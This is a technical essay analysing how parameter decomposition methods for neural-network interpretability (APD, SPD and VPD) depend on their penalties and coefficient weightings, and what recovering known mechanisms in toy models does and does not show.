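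Adding more inputs to the plane favors the whole map over a split. With n equally frequent inputs, no two of them on the same line, the best split needs 2 − 2/n pieces per input on average, and the switch comes at λ = n/2 − 1, which is 1.5 for five inputs and 49 for a hundred. The number of equally good splits also grows, because any two of the inputs can serve as the basis, so five inputs allow ten such splits.

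To test this claim about linear maps, Bushnaq and colleagues placed the SPD paper's two-by-two identity matrix inside the toy model of superposition. SPD could use 20 subcomponents for the matrix but reduced all but two to almost nothing. In a ten-dimensional version, it kept ten subcomponents. APD did not find the expected mechanisms in these models.

In the experiment, spare capacity did not lead SPD to split the map further. This does not show that the map is one component, because SPD cannot represent a component of rank two. Bushnaq and colleagues treat the two pieces as parts of one component because almost every input should need both. But the features in this model are sparse, and in the small version five of them share the plane. If exactly one feature is active and the output has to be exact, this is the five-input case above. Whether the two pieces belong together then depends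 on λ, which SPD does not have. They belong together if λ is below 1.5 and apart if it is higher.

### Unrelated circuits in one rank-one piece

SPD and VPD restrict every subcomponent to rank one instead of penalizing rank, and a strict limit can work where a penalty is too weak. When Braun and colleagues applied APD to their two-layer toy network, a low k produced components that each computed two functions, and a higher k spread some functions over several components. The Schatten penalty discouraged the two-function components but didn't prevent them. Limiting components to rank one in each layer eliminated them and nearly eliminated the spreading, even at the higher k.

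The limit works there because computing two of these functions takes a matrix of rank two. That is not true of every pair of computations. If two rank-one pieces have the same write vector u, their sum also has rank one:

```
u aᵀ  +  u bᵀ  =  u (a + b)ᵀ
```

Two rank-one pieces with a common read vector also sum to a piece of rank at most one. A rank-one piece can therefore contain many separate circuits, as long as they all share a read vector or all share a write vector.

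In a footnote to the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate this with a theoretical construction called ping-pong superposition. It fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers 21 neurons wide, with only one circuit active at a time. The circuits form eight groups of eight, and those in a group either start from or end at exactly the same neurons. The eight circuits in a group therefore sum to another rank-one matrix, which the network needs whenever any of the eight is active.

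This network can then be described with 64 small pieces or with eight merged ones. In both descriptions, every piece has rank one and each input needs exactly one piece, so L0 is 1. The plain sparsity penalty therefore does not favor the 64 pieces, even though each merged piece contains eight times as many circuits and becomes active for eight different reasons.

The same tie weakens a claim in the APD paper. Braun and colleagues expect their criteria to yield separate mechanisms for cats and for cars, rather than a "cat OR car" mechanism, unless the network has machinery dedicated to that combination. Suppose the cat piece and the car piece have the same write vector and no input needs both. The combined piece then has rank one, and its penalty on each cat or car input is 1 + λ, the same as with separate pieces, so counting components and rank cannot distinguish the two decompositions.

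Bushnaq and colleagues also saw signs of the problem in real decompositions. Some of VPD's subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the activations pointed strongly along the read vector and another when they pointed strongly against it. Because a subcomponent is linear, it writes u in the first case and −u in the second, and later non-linear steps can treat these very differently. Such a subcomponent can be split only if the two sets of activations are not on exactly the same line, because otherwise any read vector that gives zero on one set also gives zero on the other.

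### A penalty on frequent use

VPD's frequency penalty is meant to break these ties. If every causal importance is exactly 0 or 1, a subcomponent that is important at n token positions in a batch contributes

```
n × log2(1 + n)
```

and VPD divides the total by the number of positions in the batch. For importances between 0 and 1, it replaces n with the sum of the importances, each raised to a power. The plain sparsity penalty charges n for the same subcomponent.

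Suppose one piece carries two circuits, each needed at 50 positions, with no position needing both:

| Description | Plain sparsity penalty | Frequency penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One piece, needed 100 times | 100 | 666 |
| Two pieces, needed 50 times each | 100 | 567 |

Splitting a component in two lowers the frequency penalty by about one unit per use, because halving n lowers its logarithm by 1. For one ping-pong group whose eight circuits are each needed at 100 positions, the plain penalty is 800 whether the circuits are merged or separate. The frequency penalty is about 7,717 for the merged component and 5,327 for the eight separate ones together.

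Splitting has a drawback when the circuits sometimes occur together, because a position that needs both then needs two pieces instead of one. VPD's main run gave the frequency penalty half the weight of the plain one. At that weighting, if the merged piece is needed at 100 positions, two equally common circuits have a lower total penalty as separate pieces when they occur together at no more than about 10 of those positions.

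The penalty also changes how heavily every subcomponent is penalized, including those that contain only one circuit. In the main run, each training batch had 64 texts of 512 tokens. At that batch size, the two penalties total 8.5 units per use for a subcomponent needed at every position, 5.2 for one needed at one position in a hundred, and about 2 for one needed at one in ten thousand. Because n is a count within the batch, doubling the batch size adds about half a unit per use for all but the rarest subcomponents, which has the same effect as a heavier plain sparsity penalty.

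The penalty rewards any split into less frequent pieces, whether or not the uses are related. Suppose an activation has two entries, the first for "animal" and the second for "cat", and the data contain dogs, represented as (1, 0), and cats, represented as (1, 1). A rank-one piece that reads only the animal entry is needed on both. Its read vector can be divided like this:

```
(1, 0)  =  (1, -1)  +  (0, 1)
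```

The first part reads 1 on dogs and 0 on cats, and the second reads the reverse. Both parts keep the original write vector, so they add up to the original piece, and they pass the ablation test. The plain penalty is the same for the single animal piece as for the separate dog and cat pieces, but the frequency penalty is lower for the separate pieces, by the same margin as in the table.

This split works only if the two entries are equal for every cat. If they varied independently, the (1, −1) part would no longer give zero on cats, and most cats would need both parts. Real activations vary a great deal, which limits such splits. The stable count of alive subcomponents in VPD's capacity experiment also suggests that splitting does not continue indefinitely. Still, the penalty cannot distinguish a piece that contains two circuits from a piece that contains one general circuit with two separable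 kinds of input.

### Why a logarithm?

Many penalties would be larger for one frequent piece than for two rarer ones combined. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose n log₂ n largely by trial and error, but they also give an argument for it based on numerical precision.

A computer stores the entries of a subcomponent with a limited number of bits, b, so the stored version differs slightly from the ideal one. Each additional bit halves this rounding error. The error matters only at positions that need the subcomponent. If there are n of them and each suffers about the same damage, the total damage is n times the damage at one position. To keep the total below a fixed limit as n grows, the rounding error has to shrink, which takes more bits. For small errors, the damage at one position is roughly proportional to some power m of the error, which gives

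```
b  >  (1/m) × log2(n)  +  constant
```

If the damage grows with the square of the error, then m = 2, and a subcomponent needed four times as often requires one more bit per entry. The total number of bits needed to describe the subcomponent at each of the n positions that need it then grows like n log₂ n.

The argument depends on simplifying assumptions, most of which Bushnaq and colleagues state. One is that a rounding error has no effect where a subcomponent's causal importance is zero, and the same effect everywhere else for every subcomponent. In a real network, an error in one subcomponent may be far more harmful than an equal error in another. Another assumption is that a subcomponent's entries are sent again at every position that needs it. If the sender instead transmitted the whole dictionary of subcomponents once, and afterwards only named the ones in use, the extra bits for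 precision would be sent once and not multiplied by n. The logarithm is therefore reasonable for one way of communicating the decomposition, but another way would lead to a different penalty.

### Grouping the pieces again

The SPD paper grouped subcomponents by inspection. For VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues wrote an explicit procedure, which brings back the trade-off between number and rank from the APD paper. If there are k groups, the cost is

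```
sum over groups of   (times needed) × ( log2(k)  +  α × rank )
```

They explain the two terms by imagining two recipients. One receives the full list of groups in advance, so each use of a group takes only the log₂ k bits needed to name it. The other receives the description of a single input without the list, so each use must include the actual numbers in the group's matrices, and a higher rank means more numbers. α sets how much weight the second recipient gets.

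The procedure counts a subcomponent as needed when its causal importance exceeds 0.01, and a group as needed when any member is. It starts with every subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges two groups. It picks each pair at random, strongly favoring merges that give the lowest value of the objective being minimized, so that an early choice is less likely to lead to a poor grouping. It continues until one group remains, then goes back to the point at which further merging stopped lowering the objective.

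For two rank-one subcomponents that are each needed s times, let co be the fraction of one's uses at which the other is needed too. The merged group is needed (2 − co)s times, because positions that need both count once. With k large, the costs are

```
separate:   2s × (log2(k) + α)
merged:     (2 - co)s × (log2(k) + 2α)
```

Merging saves on names but adds rank at positions that need only one of the two. It lowers the cost when

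```
α  <  co / (1 - co)  ×  log2(k) / 2
```

Bushnaq and colleagues give this rule, which follows from counting a group as needed when either member is needed. Their printed formula for the penalty for a merge instead uses the symbol for the number of positions that need both members, which, taken literally, would make every merge worthwhile. Their definition in words agrees with the final rule, so the error is probably in the notation.

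With 1,024 groups, log₂ k is 10, and the rule gives these limits:

| co | Merge if α is below |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 45 |

Two subcomponents that occur together half the time form one component at α = 1 and two separate components at α = 10, even though the subcomponents and their causal importances are the same in both cases.

Each of the two pieces is needed on two of the three inputs in the plane, and both are needed on one of them, so co is 1/2. The rule then merges the pieces when α is less than half of log₂ k, which is again the switch at λ = 1/2. A penalty on rank is still needed when subcomponents are restricted to rank one, but it is chosen in the grouping step instead of in training.

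The limit also depends on k, the number of groups. At α = 5, the rule merges a pair with co above 0.43 when there are 10,000 groups, but requires co above 0.60 when there are 100. Two subcomponents with an overlap of 0.5 would therefore form one component in a large network and two in a small one, even if they did the same thing in both.

Subcomponents with unequal frequencies are harder to merge. In the continuous tie, every input needs the common subcomponent, and a tenth of the inputs also need the rare one. Merging the two lowers the penalty only if α is less than a ninth of log₂ k, or about 1.1 with 1,024 groups. Above that threshold, grouping keeps them separate, and their many possible versions remain tied.

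Another limit, which Bushnaq and colleagues point out, is that the procedure only counts subcomponents as needed together if they are needed at the same token position. An induction head, the part of a transformer that finds an earlier copy of a token and predicts what followed it, has query weights that act at the current position and key weights that act at the earlier one. The query and key subcomponents might never be needed at the same position, in which case nothing in the procedure would favor grouping them, although neither is useful without the other.

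Bushnaq and colleagues did not vary α carefully. They found most subcomponents interpretable without grouping and rarely used the groups in their analysis. They warn that the reported components may not be the best grouping. Most of the evidence from VPD is therefore about rank-one subcomponents and does not establish which of them form a single mechanism.

### Which description should be short?

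These penalties all favor short descriptions, but of different things. Sparse dictionary methods shorten the description of a network's activations, while VPD shortens the description of the parameters that matter on an input. VPD's frequency penalty is larger for each use of a common subcomponent, but its grouping penalty adds the same α for every rank-one piece, however common it is. The grouping penalty also gives every group a name of equal length, whereas efficient codes usually give common items shorter names, which would lower the penalty for common groups. The principle that the shortest description is best does not determine which of these codes to use.

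Bushnaq and colleagues ultimately want to shorten the description of the computation itself, meaning the steps that turn an input into an output. The number and size of the parameters involved are only a proxy for the length of that description. Suppose a model needs ten rank-one subcomponents on an input. If each has a separate effect, ten short descriptions are enough to explain the result. If they all feed into the same nonlinear neurons, the effect of one can depend on the others, and there are 45 pairs to consider before counting larger combinations. L0, total rank and frequency can be the same in both cases. Preliminary work in the VPD paper suggests that such interactions may be simpler than the worst case, but Bushnaq and colleagues consider that work far from definitive.

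They also expect that rank may fail as a measure of complexity in ways they have not yet noticed, beyond the one the frequency penalty addresses. They write that developing a principled, general-purpose measure of a subcomponent's computational simplicity remains an open problem.

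## How the weighting of the criteria changes the result

After researchers choose a measure of simplicity, the objective still has to combine it with other quantities. Output error, the number of components in use, and the mismatch between the components' sum and the model's weights have no common unit, so the objective uses coefficients to make them comparable. Only the ratios between the coefficients matter, because doubling all of them leaves the best decomposition unchanged.

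Take a single subcomponent. Suppose that removing it on some input causes an output error of a, and that scaling it down to a fraction m causes an error of a(1 − m)². SPD draws m at random between the causal importance g and 1, so the average error is a third of a(1 − g)². If β is the price of importance, the best g minimises

```
a (1 - g)^2 / 3  +  β g^p
```

The exponent p is a further setting, and it changes how the importance responds to the price:

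| β divided by a | Best g at p = 1 | Best g at p = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.985 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

At p = 1 the importance reaches zero once β is two thirds of a, while at p = 2 it shrinks but never reaches zero. When p is well below 1, an importance of 0.5 is penalised almost as much as an importance of 1, so the best g is either 0 or close to 1. VPD lowers p steadily from 2 to 0.4 during training because Bushnaq and colleagues find the optimisation much easier when p is high.

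Extreme weightings give useless decompositions. If APD does not penalize rank, or SPD does not penalize importance, the objective does not reward separating anything, and the whole network can stay in use on every input. If the penalty on importance is too large, the objective favors dropping even essential subcomponents, and the decomposition no longer reproduces the network's output. Each of these decompositions is the best one under its own weighting, so the objective alone cannot rule it out.

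### A quota in place of a price

APD uses k to fix the number of active components instead of penalizing each one. The difference matters when some inputs use more mechanisms than others. With a penalty, an input that uses three mechanisms can have three active components, and an input that uses none can have none. With a fixed number, APD has to activate that many components even when fewer are needed. The number is shared across a batch, so inputs that use more mechanisms can have more active components than inputs that use fewer, but the total for the batch stays the same.

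Braun and colleagues suggest that when features occur independently, a natural k is the average number of active features per input. The values they used were sometimes well away from it:

| Toy network | Average active features | k | Weight on the sum | Weight on the output | Weight on rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.25 | 0.211 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
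| 100 functions, one layer | 1 | 1.28 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 functions, two layers | 1 | 1.28 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 4 functions, built by hand | 0.2 | 0.2217 | 0.1 | 5 | 5 |

The loss coefficient for rank, relative to the one for output error, ranges from 0.7 to 10. These figures are not strictly comparable, since the networks' errors differ in scale. Braun and colleagues say that many of the differences in settings did not come from rigorous testing, and they expect that more uniform settings would give similar results. But they also say that the loss coefficients, and to a lesser extent k, significantly affect the outcome. Changes to the learning-rate schedule, the number of steps or the batch size mattered little.

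Braun and colleagues set the quota at an average of 1.28 active components per active feature, so that almost no batch would contain more active features than active components. APD fills the spare places by spreading the computation for some features over several components. When Braun and colleagues allowed only one component per input, on inputs with a single active feature, the error was large for a noticeable minority of features.

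Lowering k to 1 reduced the number of features with this problem. But about half of all batches then have more active features than components that can be active. This favors components that handle two features at once, and more of them appeared. Neither value of k gives one component for every feature, though the network and the data are the same.

Braun and colleagues report that APD often needed extensive tuning to find the correct solution. They call training "very brittle" for the network with 5 features in 2 dimensions. For that network, they also had to estimate each component's influence from the decomposed network instead of the original, a change that did not help elsewhere. They had fewer such problems with larger toy networks and suspect that the cause was interference between features, which is severe in two dimensions. They also tried replacing the quota on active components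 with a penalty for using them, but early attempts worked less well, for reasons they do not know.

### Why APD's components come out too small

The price of rank also affects the size of the components, because APD's smooth substitute for rank falls when a component shrinks. Suppose a component points in the right direction but has only a fraction s of its proper size. With the substitute in its simplest form, where the charge is proportional to size, the cost is

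```
E (1 - s)^2  +  α s
```

where E is the weight on the error and α the price of rank. The best s is 1 − α/(2E), which is below 1 whenever rank has any price at all.

In the toy model of superposition, Braun and colleagues found that the columns of APD's components were on average 0.893 times their correct length with 5 features and 0.935 times with 40, although their directions were almost exactly right. If the formula above fully explained this shrinkage, α would be 0.21E with 5 features and 0.13E with 40.

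The components still added up to the original matrix, so the missing tenth must be in other components. Deleting the component for one feature would therefore leave roughly a tenth of that feature's column in the network. Braun and colleagues suspect that interference contributes to the shrinkage. The original output contains small errors from overlapping features, and a component that has to reproduce those errors by itself can do so by including a little of its neighbours. In the network that computes 100 functions, they attribute much of the shrinkage to the quota.

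### What supports SPD's claim to robustness?

SPD replaces APD's quota, k, with a penalty on causal importance and drops the rank term. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues describe the penalty as much more forgiving to set than k, and the method as a whole as considerably more robust than APD.

The evidence for SPD comes from toy networks. On every one that APD had decomposed, SPD made fewer errors and reportedly took less tuning. It also succeeded on two networks that had been too difficult for APD, one with an identity matrix in the middle and one with its neurons spread over three layers. The result held across random seeds in the toy model of superposition, but not always in the deeper networks.

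That supports the claim that SPD is easier to use, but it does not show how much easier. The paper gives no count of failed runs for either method and no comparison in which both had the same tuning budget. The same group developed both methods and had more experience when it tuned the second. The importance coefficient also varied between experiments, from 0.003 for the smallest network to 0.000005 for the three-layer one. Part of this 600-fold range reflects different values of p and different scales of error, so it does not show whether each network needed its own narrow setting or one setting would have worked for all of them.

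Bushnaq and colleagues hypothesize that the improvement comes from removing k and the gradient-based estimates, and from how training corrects mistakes. In SPD, gradients reach nearly every subcomponent on every input, so a subcomponent that is wrongly switched off can recover, whereas APD trains only the components inside the quota.

Dropping the rank term also stops the components from shrinking. In the toy model of superposition, their lengths were within about 3 per cent of the correct values. The importances can still shrink, as in the first table, but this does less harm. An importance of 0.95 lets the method scale a subcomponent down by up to 5 per cent, but the learned subcomponent itself stays at full size.

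The robustness carried over only partly to language models. Bushnaq and colleagues write in the VPD paper that random ablations were enough in many toy settings but missed several pathologies that appeared in larger models. Christensen and Smith had also added a loss term when they applied SPD to small transformers. Each additional loss term has another coefficient to choose.

### The prices in VPD

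VPD's training loss has five terms. Bushnaq and colleagues report each term's coefficient and its value at the end of the main run, and multiplying the two gives the term's contribution to the total loss. The training code combines the importance and frequency penalties, so these two have a single combined value.

| Term | Coefficient | Final value | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the remainder | 10,000,000 | 0.0000024 | 24.0 |
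| Error under random ablations | 0.5 | 0.242 | 0.12 |
| Error under adversarial ablations | 0.5 | 0.573 | 0.29 |
| Importance penalty | 0.0002 | 1,102, jointly with the frequency penalty | 0.22, jointly |
| Frequency penalty | 0.0001 | | |

The remainder makes up about 97 per cent of the total, yet Bushnaq and colleagues find that the result is not very sensitive to its coefficient. They recommend raising the coefficient tenfold at a time until switching on all the subcomponents reproduces the model almost perfectly, and say that overshooting by a good deal is safe. A large term may have little influence on the choice between decompositions if its value is nearly the same for all of them.

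The importance penalty contributes under 1 per cent of the total, but its coefficient is among the most sensitive settings. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that the decomposition collapses if the coefficient is too high, and that too many subcomponents are active at once if it is too low. An average of 205 subcomponents are in use at each token position, so the two penalties together come to about 0.001 per subcomponent. Using one fewer is therefore worthwhile if it raises the average error under the two kinds of ablation by less than roughly 0.001.

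Bushnaq and colleagues suggest starting the frequency coefficient at half the importance coefficient. A lower value tends to produce fewer subcomponents, each with several unrelated functions. A higher value also increases the penalty each time a subcomponent is used, so the importance coefficient may have to be lowered to compensate. The two coefficients therefore have to be tuned together. The number of subcomponents is less critical. Bushnaq and colleagues advise allowing up to about twice as many as the model turns out to use.

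In their experience, the importance coefficient, the learning rate and the adversary's learning rate take the most tuning. Only the importance coefficient changes what counts as a good decomposition. The two learning rates affect whether training reaches the optimum, and the adversary's also affects how severe the ablation test is in practice. If changing either learning rate produces different components, that is a reason to doubt the optimiser before drawing conclusions about the network.

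### Sparsity and accuracy in the main run

With this weighting of the criteria, an average token position used 205 subcomponents, or 2.1 per cent of the 9,972 that stayed alive at the one-in-a-million threshold. That is between eight and nine for each of the 24 matrices, which could each have a rank of up to 768. The layers differed considerably, although all four started with 9,728 subcomponents and had the same weighting. The second layer kept 848 and used 19 of them per position, while the fourth kept 3,472 and used 92.

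How well the subcomponents reproduce the model depends on what happens to those classed as unneeded. Bushnaq and colleagues measured cross-entropy, which is lower when a model predicts text better. They also converted each result into the share of training compute the original model had used when it reached the same score. All the rules below leave out the remainder.

| What stays switched on | Cross-entropy | Share of training compute |
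|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| Every subcomponent | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Each by a random amount between its importance and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each in proportion to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The differences in cross-entropy are small, but late in training even a small improvement takes a lot of compute. A model restricted to the subcomponents that are supposedly needed predicts about as well as the original did after 12 per cent of its training.

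The random rule gives a better score than keeping only the subcomponents with importance above zero. Under the random rule, the subcomponents with zero importance run at half strength on average, and even this improves the predictions. Together they therefore contribute something that the importances leave out. With the criteria weighted this way, that contribution is too small to justify the extra subcomponents.

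A different choice of training terms could greatly improve the scores in the table. Bushnaq and colleagues note that training directly on the rule that keeps every subcomponent with importance above zero, or on the rule that scales each subcomponent by its importance, gives almost perfect scores on those rules. They leave both out of the objective because it is easy to get such scores without capturing more of the model's computation. A low error is evidence for a decomposition only if it is hard to achieve without capturing that computation.

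### Can the network set the price?

Under ideal conditions, the coefficient on the importance penalty would hardly matter. Bushnaq and colleagues argue in a footnote to the SPD paper that any value above zero would make the desired decomposition the best one, provided that training has no sampling noise, numbers have unlimited precision and inactive mechanisms have no effect on the output. The formula for a single subcomponent shows why. If removing a subcomponent does no damage, a is zero and any positive coefficient reduces its importance to zero. Otherwise, its importance stays close to 1 as long as the coefficient is small enough.

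Superposition breaks the last condition, because idle mechanisms leave small errors in the output. The minimality coefficient then has to be high enough to exclude those errors and low enough to retain the active mechanisms. When removing an active mechanism causes a much larger error than removing an idle one, a wide range of coefficients gives the same answer. Suppose the errors are 1 for active mechanisms and 0.001 for idle ones. At p = 1, any coefficient from about 0.0007 to 0.07 removes the idle mechanisms and leaves the active ones with an importance of at least 0.9. But if the errors vary continuously between those two values, changing the coefficient changes which mechanisms are kept.

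In the main VPD run, Bushnaq and colleagues usually see a sharp drop in average importance between the subcomponents the model uses and those it does not, so it is fairly clear which ones belong to the decomposition. It is less clear which ones are needed on a given input. Dropping the subcomponents with importance between 0.1 and 0.5 raises the cross-entropy from 2.95 to 3.02, so some of them matter even though they count as only partly needed.

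The SPD paper suggests several ways to narrow the range of weights on minimality. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend that the loss in performance be close to negligible, and that the remaining error be no larger than superposition could plausibly cause. Importances that rarely reach 1 suggest that the weight is too high. They also propose calibrating the weight against known mechanisms. For example, a language model's embedding matrix should have a separate mechanism for each vocabulary entry. A researcher could also insert an identity matrix into the model and check whether the method recovers it as a single unit.

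Calibration bases the weighting on a known part of the network, whereas the objective alone does not tie it to the network at all. But calibration assumes that a weighting suited to the known part also suits the unknown parts. An identity matrix that every input uses is an easy case, because its pieces are nearly always active together. Success there is little evidence that the weighting suits pieces that are active together half the time, where the choice between one component and two is most sensitive to the weighting.

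### A change of resolution or a change of cut

Changing the weighting of the criteria can change the resolution of a decomposition or its cut. In a change of resolution, the method keeps the same parts but uses more or fewer of them, or merges some into larger ones, so dropping or merging parts of the finer decomposition gives the coarser one. In a change of cut, the method divides the weights along different lines, and the two decompositions agree only if all their parts are merged back into the original weights.

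If a new weighting changes only the resolution, the network could still have one set of parts, which a researcher can describe in more or less detail. This is harder to maintain if the weighting changes where the cuts fall, unless there is an independent reason to reject one of the two results.

The masking rules in the main VPD run differ only in resolution, since they all use the same subcomponents. In the example with three inputs in a plane, raising the weight on rank also changes the resolution, replacing the whole matrix with two pieces that merge back into it. Raising the weight on importance in that example can instead change the cut. Under random ablations, the lookup table scores better than the two-piece splits once the penalty for each needed piece exceeds 3/16, and merging the table's parts cannot produce any of those splits.

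Bushnaq and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty on importance in the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, and both the pattern of subcomponents and the scores changed. With a moderate penalty, the matrix leading into the neurons had one subcomponent for each of the 100 input features. With a weak penalty, a single feature made many subcomponents important. With a strong penalty, the importances fell well below 1 and the output error rose.

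The matrix leading out of the neurons changed more. At the middle minimality penalty, SPD found 50 jointly important subcomponents there, which follow no particular set of directions. At a high penalty, the matrix had roughly one subcomponent per feature, about 100 in all, and many were also somewhat important for other features. Merging pairs of these would generally give rank-two pieces, not the 50 rank-one pieces found at the middle penalty. The two results agree only when all the pieces are merged back into the whole matrix.

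The result with a high importance penalty also resembles APD's answer for the same matrix, which Bushnaq and colleagues reject. Their own method, SPD, moves towards a similar answer when the penalty is too high, so the disagreement between APD and SPD may be due as much to the weighting as to the design of the methods. The high-penalty result has a large output error, which is a good reason to prefer the result with the middle penalty. But that reason depends on how much error is acceptable, which is itself a judgement about how to weight the criteria.

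The comparison covers only one small network, and it shows how important each subcomponent is for each feature, but not the read and write vectors. Two runs could have the same pattern of importances with different vectors, particularly among the 50 subcomponents that act together. A stricter comparison would match the vectors found at neighbouring weightings of the criteria and test whether merging accounts for the differences.

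Plots of error against L0 cannot replace such a comparison, because decompositions with different parts can occupy the same point, as the three best splits of the plane do. The plots do show how few active components a method needs for a given error. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues use them to compare VPD with transcoders. VPD has the lower error at a given L0 when each method is trained on its usual objective, but this advantage disappears when the objectives match.

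### Covering every price at once

A predictor could output, in place of a single importance, a cut-off for each subcomponent on each input, defined as the strength of the minimality penalty at which that subcomponent drops out. A researcher could choose any penalty strength afterwards, keep the subcomponents whose cut-offs lie above it, and plot the whole curve of error against L0 from one decomposition. A wide gap in the cut-offs would show that the same subcomponents are needed across a range of penalty strengths.

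In the simplified case with p close to zero and random masks, the cut-off is about a third of the damage that removing the subcomponent would do. In a real network, the cut-off would also depend on which other subcomponents had already dropped out. For example, two subcomponents that can replace each other might both have low cut-offs while both are present, but if one dropped out, the other would become essential.

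Such a method would use the same read and write vectors at every weighting of the criteria, so it could change the resolution of the decomposition but not the way it divides the weights. A researcher could test whether one division is enough by comparing the shared set of subcomponents with sets trained separately for each weighting. If the shared set did almost as well everywhere, a single division would be good enough for the whole range, though others might do equally well. If it did much worse at some weightings, the best division would depend on the weighting.

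## What recovering known mechanisms in toy models shows

When the components a method finds depend on how it weights the criteria, researchers need an independent standard to tell which decomposition is right. They look for one in toy models, small networks trained on artificial tasks, where they know, or think they know, which mechanisms the method should find. Most of the evidence that parameter decomposition discovers components rather than imposing them comes from comparing its results with these expected mechanisms.

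### One weight column per feature

The simplest case is the toy model of superposition. Its input has one number for each feature. A feature is zero 95 per cent of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

```
output  =  ReLU( Wᵀ W x  +  b )
```

Here ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the bias b is a list of constants that the network learns along with W. The network's task is to return its input. Braun and colleagues used one network with 5 features in 2 dimensions and another with 40 features in 10. In the smaller network, the five columns of W point to the corners of a regular pentagon.

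The expected decomposition has one mechanism per feature, a matrix with that feature's column of W and zeros everywhere else. When only one feature is active, the first multiplication uses only that feature's column, since every other column multiplies a zero. In the second multiplication, the other columns only add interference, and the bias and the ReLU remove most of it, so the result would be nearly the same without those columns. In the smaller network, about 90 per cent of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one.

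To score the result, Braun and colleagues used cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors agree in direction. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. For each column of W, they took the component whose corresponding column was most similar to it, and then averaged these similarities over all the columns. The result is the mean max cosine similarity, or MMCS:

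```
MMCS  =  average over j of  [ max over c of  cos( P_cj , W_j ) ]
```

where W_j is column j of W and P_cj is column j of component c. APD scored 0.998 with 5 features and 0.996 with 40. If every column were off by the same angle, that angle would be about 3.6 degrees in the first case and 5.1 degrees in the second. Apart from their shrinkage, APD's columns were therefore close to the expected ones.

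However, a decomposition can get a high MMCS without separating the mechanisms. Splitting the pentagon into its two rows, which is wrong by this standard, still scores about 0.9, because every direction in a plane lies fairly close to one of the two axes. Leaving W in one piece scores exactly 1, because column j of the only component is column j of W. MMCS measures whether each column appears in some component with the right direction, but not whether different columns are in different components. The evidence for that separation comes from the plots of the smaller network, where each component contains one column. A score that compared whole matrices would be stricter. For a regular pentagon, the undivided W has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with each expected mechanism.

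### A hundred functions and fifty neurons

The second toy model has to compute more functions than it has neurons, which Braun and colleagues call compressed computation. It has 100 input features, each active one per cent of the time with a value between −1 and 1. For a feature with value x, the correct output is x + ReLU(x). A fixed random matrix gives each feature its own direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. A layer of 50 neurons reads from this space and adds its results back to it, and the transpose of the random matrix maps the total to 100 outputs. Since the input also reaches the output directly, the neurons only have to compute the ReLU terms.

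A simple solution gives one neuron to each of 50 features and ignores the other 50. The trained network had a lower error. It treated all 100 features roughly alike, but its output for each was too small. For a feature with value 1, it output about 1.6 instead of the correct 2.

The researchers expected to find 100 mechanisms, one for each function, each using several neurons that also serve other mechanisms. They started APD with 130 components because some stop responding to any input during training. To compare the components with the original network, they multiplied how strongly each neuron reads a feature by how strongly it affects the output for that feature. For each feature, APD had a component that used the same neurons as the original network, in similar proportions.

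Braun and colleagues also tested the components by removing a random half of them at a time, either always keeping the components responsible for the active features or always removing them. The error usually rose only slightly when they kept those components, but rose a lot when they removed them. They take this as a sign that most components specialise in one function, and as a check on what they call parameter linearity, the assumption that a network's mechanisms simply add up in its weights. Because the test removes random halves, with each component either fully present or fully absent, it would probably miss a rare combination of removals that does great damage.

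Even this test exposed a fault in some components, which partly carry a second function. When the feature for that second function is active, the test does not protect the component, and about half of the random selections remove it. The errors after removing unrelated components therefore fell into two clusters, high when such a component was removed and low when it was kept.

A two-layer version splits the 50 neurons equally between the layers. APD started with 200 components and again found components that each match a single function and use neurons from both layers. But more components carried two functions than in the one-layer network. The ablation test gave similar results to before, so the components were still mostly specialised.

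### Where SPD does better

Bushnaq and colleagues ran SPD on all of these networks and on the two harder cases, the added identity matrix and the 51-neuron, three-layer network.

| Network | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | MMCS 0.998 | MMCS 1.000 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | MMCS 0.996 | MMCS 1.000 |
| The same two with an identity matrix added | Did not find the expected mechanisms | MMCS 1.000 for the columns; 2 and 10 pieces for the identity matrix |
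| 100 functions, one layer | One component per function, some with part of a second | 100 input pieces and one output block of rank 50 |
| 100 functions, two layers | As above, with more components carrying two functions | 100 input components and one output block of rank 50, all across both layers |
| 102 functions, three layers | Struggled beyond two layers | 102 input components and one output block of rank 51, all across three layers |

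SPD's MMCS is also better evidence than APD's, because an undivided matrix could not produce it. Each SPD subcomponent has rank one, so all its columns lie along one line through the origin. The columns of W are the corners of a pentagon, and no two of them lie along such a line, so a single subcomponent cannot match two columns. In the smallest network, SPD had 20 subcomponents available for W and reduced 15 of them to almost nothing.

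In the one-layer network with 100 functions, SPD's importances did not show the partial second functions that APD had produced, and the neurons' contributions were much closer to those in the original network. The match was less close in the two-layer network, where SPD's contributions were systematically a little too large. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know why, but suspect the settings.

### Is the test circular?

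Braun and colleagues treat the weight columns as ground truth because they meet the method's own criteria. The columns are faithful because they add up to W, minimal because each is needed only when its feature is active, and simple because each has rank one. The paper therefore calls them reasonable candidates for the network's mechanisms. But APD minimises a score built from the same three criteria, so finding the columns shows that the optimiser can find a decomposition that scores well. This result could not have shown that the criteria are wrong. If the rows of W had scored best, the same reasoning would have made the rows the ground truth, and a good optimiser would have found them.

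A working optimiser is still an achievement, since APD failed on the networks with an added identity matrix. But the researchers knew which mechanisms the method should find while they tuned it, and nobody knows that when decomposing a language model.

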